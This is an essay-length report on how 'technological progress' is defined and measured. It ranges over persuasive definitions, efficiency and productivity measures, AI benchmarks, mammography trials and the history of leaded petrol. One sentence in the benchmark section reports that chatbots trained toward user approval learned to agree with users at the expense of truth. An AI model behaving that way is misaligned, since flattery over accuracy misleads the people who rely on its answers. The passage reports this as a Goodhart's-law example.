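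Pekka Väyrynen doubts that the evaluation conveyed by a word like "chaste" is part of its meaning, though he notes in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* that on the standard view it is. His explanation starts from the social fact that most people who call someone chaste approve of chastity. Everybody knows this, so listeners take the approval for granted. It is normally in the background of a conversation rather than the speaker's point.

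Väyrynen's evidence comes from people who reject the morality behind "chaste". They avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they also avoid saying "Isolde isn't chaste" and asking "Is Isolde chaste?" If the praise were part of what "chaste" asserts, it should disappear in a denial or a question, whereas a background assumption would remain. These people can also set the praise aside by saying that Isolde is chaste, whether or not that is a good thing. Denying the evaluation bluntly works much less well. Most people find it odd to call someone selfish for taking the last piece of cake and then add that this implies nothing bad, and Willemsen and Reuter confirmed such judgments about thick terms experimentally in 2021. Their result counts against treating the evaluation as a mere hint, which a speaker could easily deny, but it does not refute Väyrynen, who expects people to be able to set the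 evaluation aside only in less direct ways.

On his view, "nerve gas was technological progress" can be true, though a person who says it without a caveat will seem to approve. "Whether or not it was a good thing, nerve gas was technological progress" sounds natural, as he would predict. His view could also explain why "Are you against technological progress?" is an awkward question for someone who doubts that new capabilities are generally good, since both "yes" and "no" seem to accept that they are.

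### How a definition transfers approval

Whichever analysis is right, the meaning of a word cannot prove that a weapon is good. Consider these three lines:

> Nerve gas lets people do something they could not do before. So nerve gas is technological progress. So nerve gas is good in some way.

Philippa Foot defended reasoning of this form for the word "rude". She argued that an act is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. Critics offered "lewd" as a counterexample, since a person can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and deny, without contradiction, that it is bad in any way. Similarly, a person can agree that nerve gas gave people a new ability and deny that it was good in any way. Someone who values every new ability may accept the conclusion, but because of that value, not because of what the words mean. Whichever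 sense "technological progress" has, one of the two steps needs a separate argument.

A persuasive definition hides the lack of an argument. Stevenson (1938), in *Persuasive Definitions*, introduced the idea with a dispute about whether a friend is cultured. One speaker points out that the friend has little education and makes few literary references. The other answers that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, which the friend has plenty of. People's admiration for culture then goes to a different quality. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from the French research laboratory ICAR, quotes Stevenson's account. A persuasive definition uses a familiar word that has both a descriptive meaning and a strong emotional one. It changes the descriptive meaning, often by making it less vague, and leaves the emotional meaning as it was. This redirects people's attitudes, whether or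 not the speaker does it consciously.

Defining progress as capability growth can redirect them in four steps:

1. Listeners already approve of progress. They learned the word from cases such as vaccines and electric light, in which people could do more and also lived better.
2. A speaker defines technological progress as any increase in what people can do with technology. This looks like harmless precision, because it fits all the familiar cases.
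3. A new device increases what people can do, so by the definition it is technological progress.
4. Listeners, whose feelings about progress have not changed, now approve of the device.

No one has given a reason to think that the device does good. The approval implied by the word "progress" does not transfer to nerve gas, because everybody knows what the gas is for. It transfers more easily to a capability whose effects nobody knows yet. One remedy is to replace "progress" with "capability growth". "We should welcome this device because it is capability growth" plainly needs another premise.

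A critic who insists that only what helps people is real progress keeps the word's praise but narrows what it describes. This is a persuasive definition, and the word "real" is often a sign of one. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, quotes Aldous Huxley's joke about brewers whose "true temperance" includes claret at every meal and plenty of whisky in the evening. Stevenson also described the persuasive quasi-definition, which changes the feeling a word carries but not what it describes. People who say "that's progress for you" when a motorway destroys a village are doing something similar.

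A persuasive definition can be legitimate. Gandhi reportedly defined victory as an outcome in which the defeated do not hate the victor, and Aberdein finds this acceptable because listeners can see that Gandhi is redefining the word and can guess why. In a serious argument, Aberdein thinks, the speaker has to make the redefinition plain, defend it, and explain why the new idea should have the old name. An engineer who announces that "progress" will mean only greater capability has made the redefinition plain. If the engineer later asks for public money on the ground that everyone wants progress, listeners are also entitled to a defense of the definition and an explanation of why greater capability should be called "progress".

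### When "progress is good" is true by definition

If "progress" means change for the better, then "progress is good" means only that changes for the better are good. The definition protects that sentence from critics, but it leaves open whether vaccines or nerve gas did any good.

The new definition also rewords the dispute without settling it. Suppose two historians agree that nerve gas was progress, in the sense of capability growth, but disagree about whether such progress is good. Under the new definition, they would agree that progress is good but disagree about whether nerve gas was progress. They would still need the same evidence, such as how many people the gas has killed, whether fear of retaliation kept armies from using it, and whether the research led to useful insecticides.

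Defining progress as beneficial change can also distort the record. A historian who uses this definition to survey two centuries of technological progress will find no harmful inventions, because the definition excludes them. The survey then looks like strong evidence that new technology does good, although it left out the inventions that did harm. A historian who uses "progress" to mean growth in capability has to include nerve gas as well as penicillin, so evidence could support or refute the claim that progress is good.

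The evaluative definition is also useful because it obliges a speaker who calls a device progress to show that the device has made things better. This helps only if listeners actually ask the speaker to show it.

### Does context remove the ambiguity?

A natural reply is that this worry is unnecessary, because ordinary speakers can tell from context what "progress" means. Nobody who hears that builders are making progress concludes that the speaker admires the building. Caruana quotes Pope Paul VI, who wrote that "every kind of progress is a double-edged sword", necessary for human growth but able to enslave people who treat it as the supreme good. Readers don't take the pope to mean that improvements make things worse.

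Some words have separate descriptive and evaluative uses. Philosophers have studied "artist", which can mean a person who makes sculptures for a living or a person who lives up to what an artist should be, so someone can be an artist in one sense and not in the other. "In one sense nerve gas was progress, and in another it was no progress at all" sounds equally natural, while "cruel" is harder to hear that way. Two uses of "progress" would explain why adding "technological" makes the praise easier to withdraw, since the adjective helps listeners choose the descriptive sense. It is still an open question whether such a word expresses one concept with two sides or has two related meanings.

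But context is harder to control in an argument than in a single sentence, because it can change from one sentence to the next. Aberdein contrasts words like "bank", whose meanings are clearly distinct, with words like "socialism", which has many subtly different meanings, so speakers have to specify which one they intend. "Progress" is closer to "socialism". Wilkinson's list of political parties suggests that the word keeps its favourable tone even when its meaning changes greatly. The Congressional Progressive Caucus on the American left, Norway's right-wing Progress Party and an agrarian party in Iceland all use a form of the word in their names. Canada had a Progressive Conservative Party for sixty years. Parties with such different programmes presumably expect voters to like the word whatever it stands for, though they could be wrong about its effect.

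Most of this evidence consists of single examples and judgments about odd sentences, which not everyone shares. To test the reply more directly, researchers could describe a new device to one group as technological progress and to another as something that lets people do more than before, then ask both groups whether it is good for society. If the first group rated the device higher, the word "progress" would be adding approval that context had not removed.

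A study of how scientists talk found that they describe the aim of science as knowledge and not merely truth. Niiniluoto replied that this finding cannot settle what scientific progress is. Similarly, a survey could establish what people mean by "technological progress", but not whether nerve gas, or any other invention, has made the world better.

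## What values are built into the measures of technological progress?

To measure technological progress, somebody first has to decide what to count, and that decision treats some results as worth having and leaves others out. Engineers measure how efficiently a device does its job, economists how much a country produces from its labour and machinery, and AI researchers how well a model scores on a set of tasks. Such measures may appeal to someone tired of arguing over the word "progress", because people with opposed politics can check the figures and agree on them.

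### Efficiency at a given purpose

The philosopher Miguel Ángel Quintanilla (1998), in *Technical Systems and Technical Progress*, tried to define a measure of technical efficiency that does not depend on anyone's values. His unit is the technical system, which includes people as well as devices. A washing machine forms one together with the clothes, water, soap and electricity it needs and the person who switches it on. Each system has a set of intended objectives, O, and a set of actual results, R. Effectiveness is the share of the objectives that the system achieves:

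> F = |O ∩ R| / |O|

Here O ∩ R contains the results that somebody intended, and the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. Efficiency also takes account of results that nobody intended, by dividing by everything that is in either set:

> E = |O ∩ R| / |O ∪ R|

Suppose a user wants four things from a wash: clean clothes, no damage, no soap left in the fabric and a cycle of under an hour. An old machine achieves three of them, but it keeps the neighbours awake and pollutes a stream. Its effectiveness is 3/4, or 75%. Its efficiency is 3/6, or 50%, because the two side effects are added to the four goals in the denominator. A new machine that achieves all four goals with the same side effects is 100% effective and 4/6, or about 67%, efficient. Quintanilla's examples of high effectiveness with low efficiency include fighting pests with DDT and winning wars with atomic bombs.

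He argues that such figures are objective because users can agree on what a machine does even if one cares most about saving water and another about white shirts. Users can agree on that description, but calculating efficiency also requires deciding how to count and weigh the results. The formula counts each result once, so a noisy spin cycle weighs as much as a polluted stream. An environmentalist could list the stream's dead fish, algae and smell as three results, and the new machine's efficiency would drop to 4/8, or 50%. Unintended benefits, such as waste heat that warms a cold kitchen, also lower the score because the formula counts every unintended result against the machine.

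The formula also takes the purpose as given. A nerve gas that killed every enemy soldier and did nothing else would be perfectly efficient by this measure. Quintanilla acknowledges that a theory of technological progress "can not avoid value questions", because choosing the objectives is part of defining the system and affects how people live. His theory contains a further value judgment because it recommends innovation as well as efficiency. By innovation he means extending technical systems to ever more parts of reality. Anyone who wants to leave some of those parts alone, such as a wild river, has a reason to reject that recommendation.

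Even engineers who agree on a system's purpose have to decide which of its effects to count. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of self-driving cars. Automation cuts the emissions from operating a car by 21% on average, because the software drives more economically. But it also makes travel less tiresome, so people travel more. Over the full life cycle, including manufacturing and new infrastructure, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than electric cars with human drivers. The same cars can therefore count as progress to an engineer responsible for the vehicle and as a step backward to a climate scientist.

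### Output per unit of input

Economists often measure technological progress by a remainder. They take the growth in a country's output, subtract the part that comes from using more machinery and more labour, and credit the rest to technology. The method, which Robert Solow made standard in 1957, is called growth accounting. It usually starts from the assumption that output Y depends on capital K, labour L and a level of productivity A:

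> Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Writing g for a yearly growth rate, the formula becomes, for small changes:

> g(A) = g(Y) − α × g(K) − (1 − α) × g(L)

The remainder, g(A), is the growth of total factor productivity. It includes the effects of new technology, but also those of better management, bad harvests and statistical errors. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a measure of our ignorance.

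Suppose a town's factories raise their yearly output from £100 million to £103 million, using 3% more capital and the same hours of work. With α at one third, productivity has grown by 3 − 1 − 0 = 2%. But suppose the factories did this by switching to a process that pollutes the river, causing £3 million a year of harm to residents' health and enjoyment of the river. This harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision. The factories don't pay for it, so it doesn't enter any of the growth rates, and measured progress is still 2%. If the damage were subtracted, output would have stayed at £100 million and productivity would have changed by 0 − 1 − 0 = −1%.

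The omission also makes clean technology look less productive than it is. If the town made its factories install filters, the filters would require capital and labour without adding to what the factories sell, so measured productivity would fall while the river recovered.

Economists know that output is not welfare, and some subtract estimates of environmental damage from it. No market sets a price on a polluted river or a shortened life, so they have to make a value judgment to choose one. Market prices also bring in value judgments. A product adds to output in proportion to what buyers pay for it, so a baldness treatment for rich men can add more than a malaria drug for people who have almost no money. Quintanilla looked for an alternative to economic efficiency because economic efficiency depends on values such as market prices, which he attributed to subjective appraisals or to social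 and economic conditions, and not to technology.

### Scores on chosen tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In AI, benchmarks have largely replaced the engineer's efficiency figure, because one model can serve thousands of purposes and nobody can test them all. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treats benchmarks as proxies. Few people need software to sort the photographs in the image benchmark ImageNet, but researchers cared about the scores because a model that did well was likely to recognise other images too.

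A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The test questions may have been in its training data, or it may have learned a shortcut. Nguyen describes image classifiers that recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach, because they had partly learned to recognise grass. He also cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. For example, when developers trained chatbots to give answers that users liked, the chatbots learned to agree with users at the expense of the truth.

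Rankings also depend on which tasks the testers choose, a problem researchers call the benchmark lottery. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on reading medical scans, while model B scores 70 and 80. Both average 75. If the testers add a second coding test with similar results, A leads 80 to about 73. If they add a second scan test instead, B leads about 77 to 70. By choosing the tests, the testers decide how much coding matters compared with medicine, and any law that capped AI by a capability score would depend on that kind of decision.

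In *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, Qiu (2026) argues that image processing researchers use "progress" for three achievements. Benchmark progress is a better score on a fixed dataset. Method progress is a better technique under stated conditions. Problem progress is a better understanding of, or solution to, the problem people actually have. A gain in one may or may not contribute to the next.

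Qiu's example is software that adds detail to low-resolution photographs. Many benchmarks use sharp photographs that a computer has shrunk, and score the software on how well it restores the originals. Real cameras lose detail in other ways, through their optics and sensors, so the software that scores best may do badly on real low-resolution photographs. And if two different scenes would have produced the same blurred photograph, no model can determine from it which one was in front of the camera. The software can only fill in what is likely, which may be good enough for a holiday picture but not for identifying a suspect. Qiu concludes that a method with a slightly lower score can be the greater advance if it works well with unfamiliar cameras or makes its uncertainty visible.

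There is a similar gap in medicine between a model's score and its usefulness. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, which is now several generations old, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. One trial with an old model can't show how much doctors would gain from AI today, but it does show that people can have access to a high-scoring model and still score well below it.

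Problem progress comes closest to improvement in this report's sense, but solving a problem isn't necessarily an improvement. Software that really did sharpen poor photographs would solve a problem for a police force that wants to identify everyone at a demonstration, but solving that problem might not be good.

### What AI researchers have counted as success

The most detailed evidence about AI researchers' values is now historical. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every property that each sentence presented as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added other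 values as they found them.

Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers, the ability to generalise in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need of society, and another 17 named one without explaining how the work would help to meet it. Only 15 explained this, and the team judged four of these explanations to be rigorous. Ninety-eight papers did not refer to possible harm, one mentioned it and one discussed it.

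Pairs of readers checked 40% of the papers independently. They agreed on 87% of their decisions about which values a paper contained, but this agreement was only moderate once the team allowed for chance. The counts for social need and harm are more reliable because the readers agreed more closely on them.

These figures show that researchers could publish at the best conferences, and become widely cited, without saying whom their work would help or hurt. They don't show that the researchers were indifferent to society, since someone who proves that an algorithm converges may have nothing useful to say about its social effects. Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that researchers defined values such as performance in ways that concentrate power. They point out that the share of these papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55% in ten years. That is good evidence of who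 was doing the research, but weaker evidence for their argument, because companies and universities could both have wanted higher scores.

The sample also ends before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors about the wider effects of their work. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues extended the study to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 and found that values differ by subfield. Computer vision papers stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, while papers on the ethics of computing and on how people use computers were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty or efficiency. Their software searched for telltale words, a method that Birhane's team had tested and found to miss values expressed indirectly. No count on this scale covers the years since 2022.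 Pérez-Ortiz still relied on Birhane's figures in 2026 when she wrote that AI researchers equate progress with optimisation and expansion.

Critics also question the goal that the scores are supposed to bring closer. For several companies and many researchers, this is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that people mean different things by the term, so their agreement on the goal is partly an illusion. The paper also objects to treating the goal as purely technical. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". That definition values work as the market does, so it includes a nurse's paid care for an elderly parent but not the same care given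 unpaid by a daughter.

A supporter of AGI can reply that generality is a reasonable goal for engineers, since one general system could help with many problems that people already recognise. This is a good reason to build general systems if they do help, but it makes AGI a means and doesn't settle which problems to work on. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues prefer many specific goals, and suggest that if the field needs a single one, it should be to support and benefit human beings. Few people would object to that goal, but it gives researchers little help in choosing between two projects that benefit different people. *Making Intelligence* (2022) compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests and argues that research on either embodies ethical and political values even when it appears neutral. If so, even a better benchmark would embody values, though its designers could at least state which ones they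 had chosen.

### Solved problems and understanding in mathematics

Measuring progress involves a value judgment even in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. In September 2026, Terence Tao posted a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. But they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight, and said that companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

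Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came a week after AI had settled one of the biggest open problems. Gans (2026) wrote in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that it should have been one of the most exciting weeks in mathematics. He compared the mathematicians' loss to the decline of library shelves. Students who went to fetch one book used to notice a better one beside it, which doesn't happen when they download the book.

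The medallists' case depends on a past link between solving problems and understanding them. A famous problem stayed open because existing ideas were not enough to solve it, so a solution meant that someone had found new ones. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it from a textbook. The number of solved problems was a good proxy for understanding as long as people had to understand the problems to solve them. An AI system can now produce a proof before any person has grasped its ideas. The medallists fear that a flood of "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop, and that AI's ideas will never reach their full potential unless mathematicians are willing to work on them.

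This view of mathematics is older than the dispute. William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026). According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, the AI industry instead regards proving theorems as a key step towards a more general ability to reason. By that standard, a solved problem is progress even if no mathematician learns anything from it.

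One reply is that solved problems have value of their own. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies concerned, makes this argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". People who think that mathematical truths exist whether or not anyone grasps them should welcome a machine that finds more of them. Mathematicians already build on theorems they do not fully understand, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen also compares hard problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great ingenuity and now takes a satellite receiver, and nobody misses the difficulty.

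The comparison works when people want the answer and don't need to know how it was reached. A sailor wants to know where the ship is, and an engineer may need to know only that an encryption method is secure. The comparison works less well for a researcher deciding which question to ask next, because learning only that a statement is true gives little guidance.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) denies that the profession has one primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others have the opposite priority, and he thinks having both has been good for the subject. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. But he also tells a story that supports the medallists. At about eleven, he tried and failed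 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but in the process he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he understood that topic much better when he later met it in class.

The disagreement is partly about value and partly about fact. More evidence won't settle whether a truth that nobody understands is worth having, but it could show whether AI's proofs leave mathematicians understanding less. The medallists argue that they will but offer no data, and they acknowledge that AI could also deepen the study of mathematics. M. Levent Doğan, whose response appeared beside Nguyen's in Proofs and Prompts, also sees some inconsistency in the complaint, since universities have long judged mathematicians by counting their papers and it would be strange to blame machines for producing what the profession chose to reward. Understanding is harder to count than papers or solved problems,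 so people who need a number tend to count those instead.

### A measure tied to patients

In medicine, researchers can often test whether a new capability helps the people it is meant for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

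The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors find before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be chance. The trial was designed only to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it did show this. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 without it, or about one more for every 700 women. They caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8%, without raising more false alarms. The number of scan readings fell by 44%, according to the review by Sánchez.

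This is much better evidence of improvement than a benchmark score, because it compares two groups of real patients under normal conditions. It still contains value judgments. The 20% margin means the researchers would have accepted AI as no worse than two radiologists even if it had led to somewhat more missed cancers. People might reasonably accept that risk where radiologists are scarce, but a patient might want a smaller margin.

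The measures also leave out what patients care about most. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither breast cancer deaths nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Overdiagnosis would make the results look better than they are, because harmless cancers found by screening count as cancers caught. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to do harm, and only longer follow-up can show how many lives the extra detection saves.

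### Who gains and who loses

A total or an average doesn't show how a change affects different people. Pérez-Ortiz gives the example of drones that help farmers use less pesticide. The drones are a success when measured by the amount of chemicals on a field. But most smallholders can't afford them, so the drones help large farms expand and leave smallholders worse off, which can't be seen from measurements of pesticide use.

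Suppose a new machine raises one household's income from £200,000 to £210,000 and cuts another's from £20,000 to £14,000. Total income rises by £4,000, so a measure of output shows progress. Adding the two changes treats a pound as equally valuable to both households. Someone who thinks proportional changes matter more than absolute ones will compare a 5% gain with a 30% loss and call the result regress.

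Economists' standard defence of the total is a test that goes back to work by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939. A change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Here, the richer household could pay the poorer one £6,000 to make up its loss and still be £4,000 better off. Almost any standard would count the change as an improvement if that payment were made, because one household would be better off and neither would be worse off. Without the payment, the change still passes the test, even though the poorer household has lost nearly a third of its income.

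Hicks replied that the losers from one change are likely to gain from others, so that over a long enough time nearly everyone comes out ahead. This is plausible if gains and losses fall more or less at random, but much less so if the same people keep losing, as smallholders may when each new machine suits large farms. Governments can also tax the winners to support the losers, so the case for a new machine depends partly on whether they will.

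Some losses cannot be compensated. If AI-supported screening does lead to overdiagnosis, some women will have surgery for a cancer that would never have harmed them, while others will live longer because a radiologist found theirs early. The women who live longer cannot give any of that time to those who had needless surgery. Screening is usually justified on the grounds that no woman knows beforehand which group she would be in, and that each can weigh the odds and decline. A family living downstream of a polluting factory cannot decline the risk in this way.

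## When does a new capability count as a step backwards?

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a compound of lead stopped car engines from knocking. Knocking happens when part of the fuel in a cylinder ignites at the wrong moment, which limits performance and can damage the engine. The discovery was a growth in capability because it let engines deliver more power from the same fuel. But petrol containing the compound also put lead, a poison that does most damage to children's brains, into the air of cities around the world. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars did not stop until 2021.

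Few people now doubt that leaded petrol was a step backwards. But philosophers and critics of technology explain why in different ways, and their explanations can lead to different judgments about a capability whose effects are still uncertain.

### A century of leaded petrol

An early warning came in October 1924, when five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing tetraethyl lead, the compound added to petrol. The US Surgeon General called a conference the next year, and the experts he then appointed found no good grounds for a ban. They asked for further research, and the industry paid for most of it. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead, according to The Irish Times' *UN hosts online ‘celebration’ to mark end of leaded petrol*. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on the risks facing civilisation, reports that American cars released more than 200 million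 pounds of lead in 1979.

Rich countries had phased out leaded petrol by 2000, but Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* notes that 117 countries still used it less than 20 years before the worldwide phase-out was complete. Algeria, the last country using it in vehicles, ran out in July 2021. That was nearly a century after doctors first warned about it, according to Arab News' *Eradication of leaded petrol to save $2.4tr for global economy* (2021). Some light aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

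The harm from leaded petrol is hard to count, partly because the best-known totals cover lead from every source. In its account of Midgley's invention, the Consilience Project cites an estimate that lead killed 5.5 million people through heart disease in 2019, but that figure includes lead from other sources. *Lead-Based Decorative Paints* lists paint, mining and battery recycling among them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure*, put deaths from all lead in 2019 at 0.90 million, using the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates what people die and fall ill from.

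The first figure is about six times the second, largely because the second counts heart disease only when lead causes it by raising blood pressure. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* reports that the same project's newer estimates are substantially higher than its earlier ones. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* quotes a comparison in which even 0.9 million deaths a year would rank lead between HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis as a cause of death.

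Zhou and colleagues also found that yearly deaths had risen from 0.53 million in 1990, while many countries were removing lead from petrol. The rise doesn't show that the bans failed, because the world's population had grown and aged, the other sources of lead remained, and people who died in 2019 had absorbed lead for decades. Blood tests are better evidence of what the bans did. Attina and Trasande (2013), in *Economic Costs of Childhood Lead Exposure in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, report that children's blood lead levels have fallen worldwide, especially since lead was removed from petrol.

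The UN Environment Programme, which campaigned against leaded petrol from 2002, expected ending its use to prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That is more than Zhou and colleagues attribute to all lead in 2019, presumably because the programme was comparing a world without leaded petrol to one that had kept it. Zhou and colleagues estimated deaths in a world that had almost stopped using it.

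The programme also expected a saving of $2.44 trillion. The Irish Times reported nearly the same sum as a reduction in health costs. Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces the figure to a 2010 study led from California State University, Northridge, which also counted wider economic gains and a fall in crime. The estimate would be lower for anyone who doubts that lead causes crime. Leaded petrol did enormous harm, but there is no firm estimate of the total.

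### Harms and benefits

Under the simplest test, a new capability counts as a step backwards if its total harms to people exceed its total benefits.

Whether a new capability counts as a step backwards depends on what it is compared with. Midgley knew that ethanol also prevented knocking, though his company could not control its supply as it could that of a patented additive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lead brought a benefit of 10 and a harm of 3, while ethanol would have brought a benefit of 8 and no harm. Leaded petrol's net benefit is then 10 − 3 = 7, which is a gain of 7 over engines that knock but a loss of 1 compared with ethanol. The real harm was probably large enough to make leaded petrol a step backwards in both comparisons, but for a less poisonous product the answer could depend on which comparison is used.

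Testing whether a capability's harms exceed its benefits works best in hindsight. In 1921 nobody knew how many cars there would be or what decades of low doses of lead would do to a child. If the harms exceeded the benefits, leaded petrol was a step backwards even if nobody knew it, but that doesn't show that its inventor acted unreasonably. A regulator deciding in advance can weigh each possible harm by its probability, but for a new substance the probabilities may be guesses. By 1925 the deaths at the refinery had at least made it clear which harm to look for.

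Adding up gains and losses also requires a common scale. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2017) thinks that no set of indicators can replace an intelligent conversation about trade-offs. Wilkinson cites Isaiah Berlin's stronger view that no "super-standard" exists for comparing whole scales of value, and that nobody could therefore say whether more liberty with less equality is an improvement overall. Judging leaded petrol hardly requires such a precise scale, because few people would trade a child's intelligence for a smoother engine when another additive was available.

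### Who deals with the side effects?

Under a test proposed by the Consilience Project, a change is progress only if its externalities are systematically identified and internalised "as far as reasonably possible". Internalising an externality means preventing the harm or making those responsible bear it instead of outsiders. Leaded petrol failed this test by the mid-1920s. Its makers knew that the lead compound was poisonous, but sold it before anyone had studied the effects of long exposure and left the public to bear them. Because the test doesn't depend on a final total, a regulator could have reached this verdict in 1925 without knowing how many people would die.

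A new capability can fail this test without being a step backwards. An inventor who checks nothing may still produce something useful and harmless. This standard would not count the invention as progress, but it would not be regress either, since nobody would be worse off.

Vaccines show how much depends on the word "reasonably". When Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, nobody had a method for finding rare side effects. Doctors later passed the vaccine from one person's arm to another's, and sometimes passed on syphilis with it. Vaccination eventually eradicated smallpox. The oral polio vaccine uses a weakened live virus, which can in rare cases spread from a vaccinated child, regain its strength and paralyse someone who never took the vaccine, an externality in the strict sense. Health authorities track these cases but have not been able to prevent them all.

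If makers had to eliminate every side effect, neither vaccine would count as progress, and almost nothing else would either. If makers only have to do what is reasonable, both vaccines count. But then somebody must decide how much testing is reasonable, and Midgley's employers could have argued that a twenty-year study of exhaust fumes was too much to ask. To answer them, a regulator has to weigh the possible harm of selling the fuel early against the benefit of having it sooner, which is the calculation the test seemed to avoid.

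The Consilience Project also argues that cases such as asbestos, thalidomide and the painkiller Vioxx are not exceptions, and that people misjudge the effects of new technologies more often than not. It chose these examples for the harm they did, so they show that misjudgments can be terrible but not how common they are.

### Tools that outgrow their purpose

The social critic Ivan Illich thought that useful tools become harmful as people rely on them more. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he argued that tools and institutions pass two watersheds. They begin to work well at the first, and past the second, further growth defeats their purpose. Illich dated medicine's first watershed to about 1913, when a patient began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment from a trained doctor.

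His best-known example is the car. In *Energy and Equity* (1974) Illich estimated that a typical American man gave 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles:

> 7,500 miles / 1,600 hours = 4.7 miles per hour

This is little faster than a brisk walk. The sum counts an hour in the office as an hour on the road, and leaves out what a car can do that a walker can't, such as getting a sick child to hospital at night. The argument behind it is stronger. Once most people drive, shops and workplaces move further apart, and a person without a car can reach fewer places than before. Drivers also need the car for errands they used to do on foot.

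On this account, the lead in petrol hardly affects whether the car was a step backwards. Lead prevented knocking however much of it people burned, so it never defeated its own purpose, though it did help engineers build powerful engines and so helped the car spread. If Illich was right about cars, ending leaded petrol removed a poison but didn't undo the step backwards. Someone who adds up harms and benefits can count unleaded cars as much better than leaded ones, and perhaps even as progress over life without cars.

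Illich's test is also hard to use in advance, because he gave no general method for locating the second watershed before a society has passed it. A tool may also pass it much earlier for some people than for others.

### Whose problem did it solve?

Kitcher treats progress as movement away from problems and leaves the judgment to everyone a change affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the procedure he proposes for morality. A situation is problematic at first sight if a person or group resents it. To find out whether it needs changing, everyone it affects would have to discuss it with full information and sympathy for one another. A solution is justified if all of them would endorse it.

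One way to extend this to technology is to call a capability a step backwards if the people it affects, after such a discussion, would rather have kept the old problem than taken on the new ones. Leaded fuel reduced knocking, which was a problem for drivers and car makers, but it exposed refinery workers and children living beside busy roads to lead, and many of those children were not yet born in 1921. It is hard to imagine their parents endorsing the fuel if they had known what it would do, especially when ethanol was available. The 1925 conference included representatives of labour, industry and medicine, but none of them had, or could have had, full information.

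So this test is no easier to complete beforehand than the sum of harms and benefits, but it does give a reason to ask who is missing from the discussion. A chemist who consults only motorists will hear about engine knock, but may not hear the concerns of other people who breathe the exhaust.

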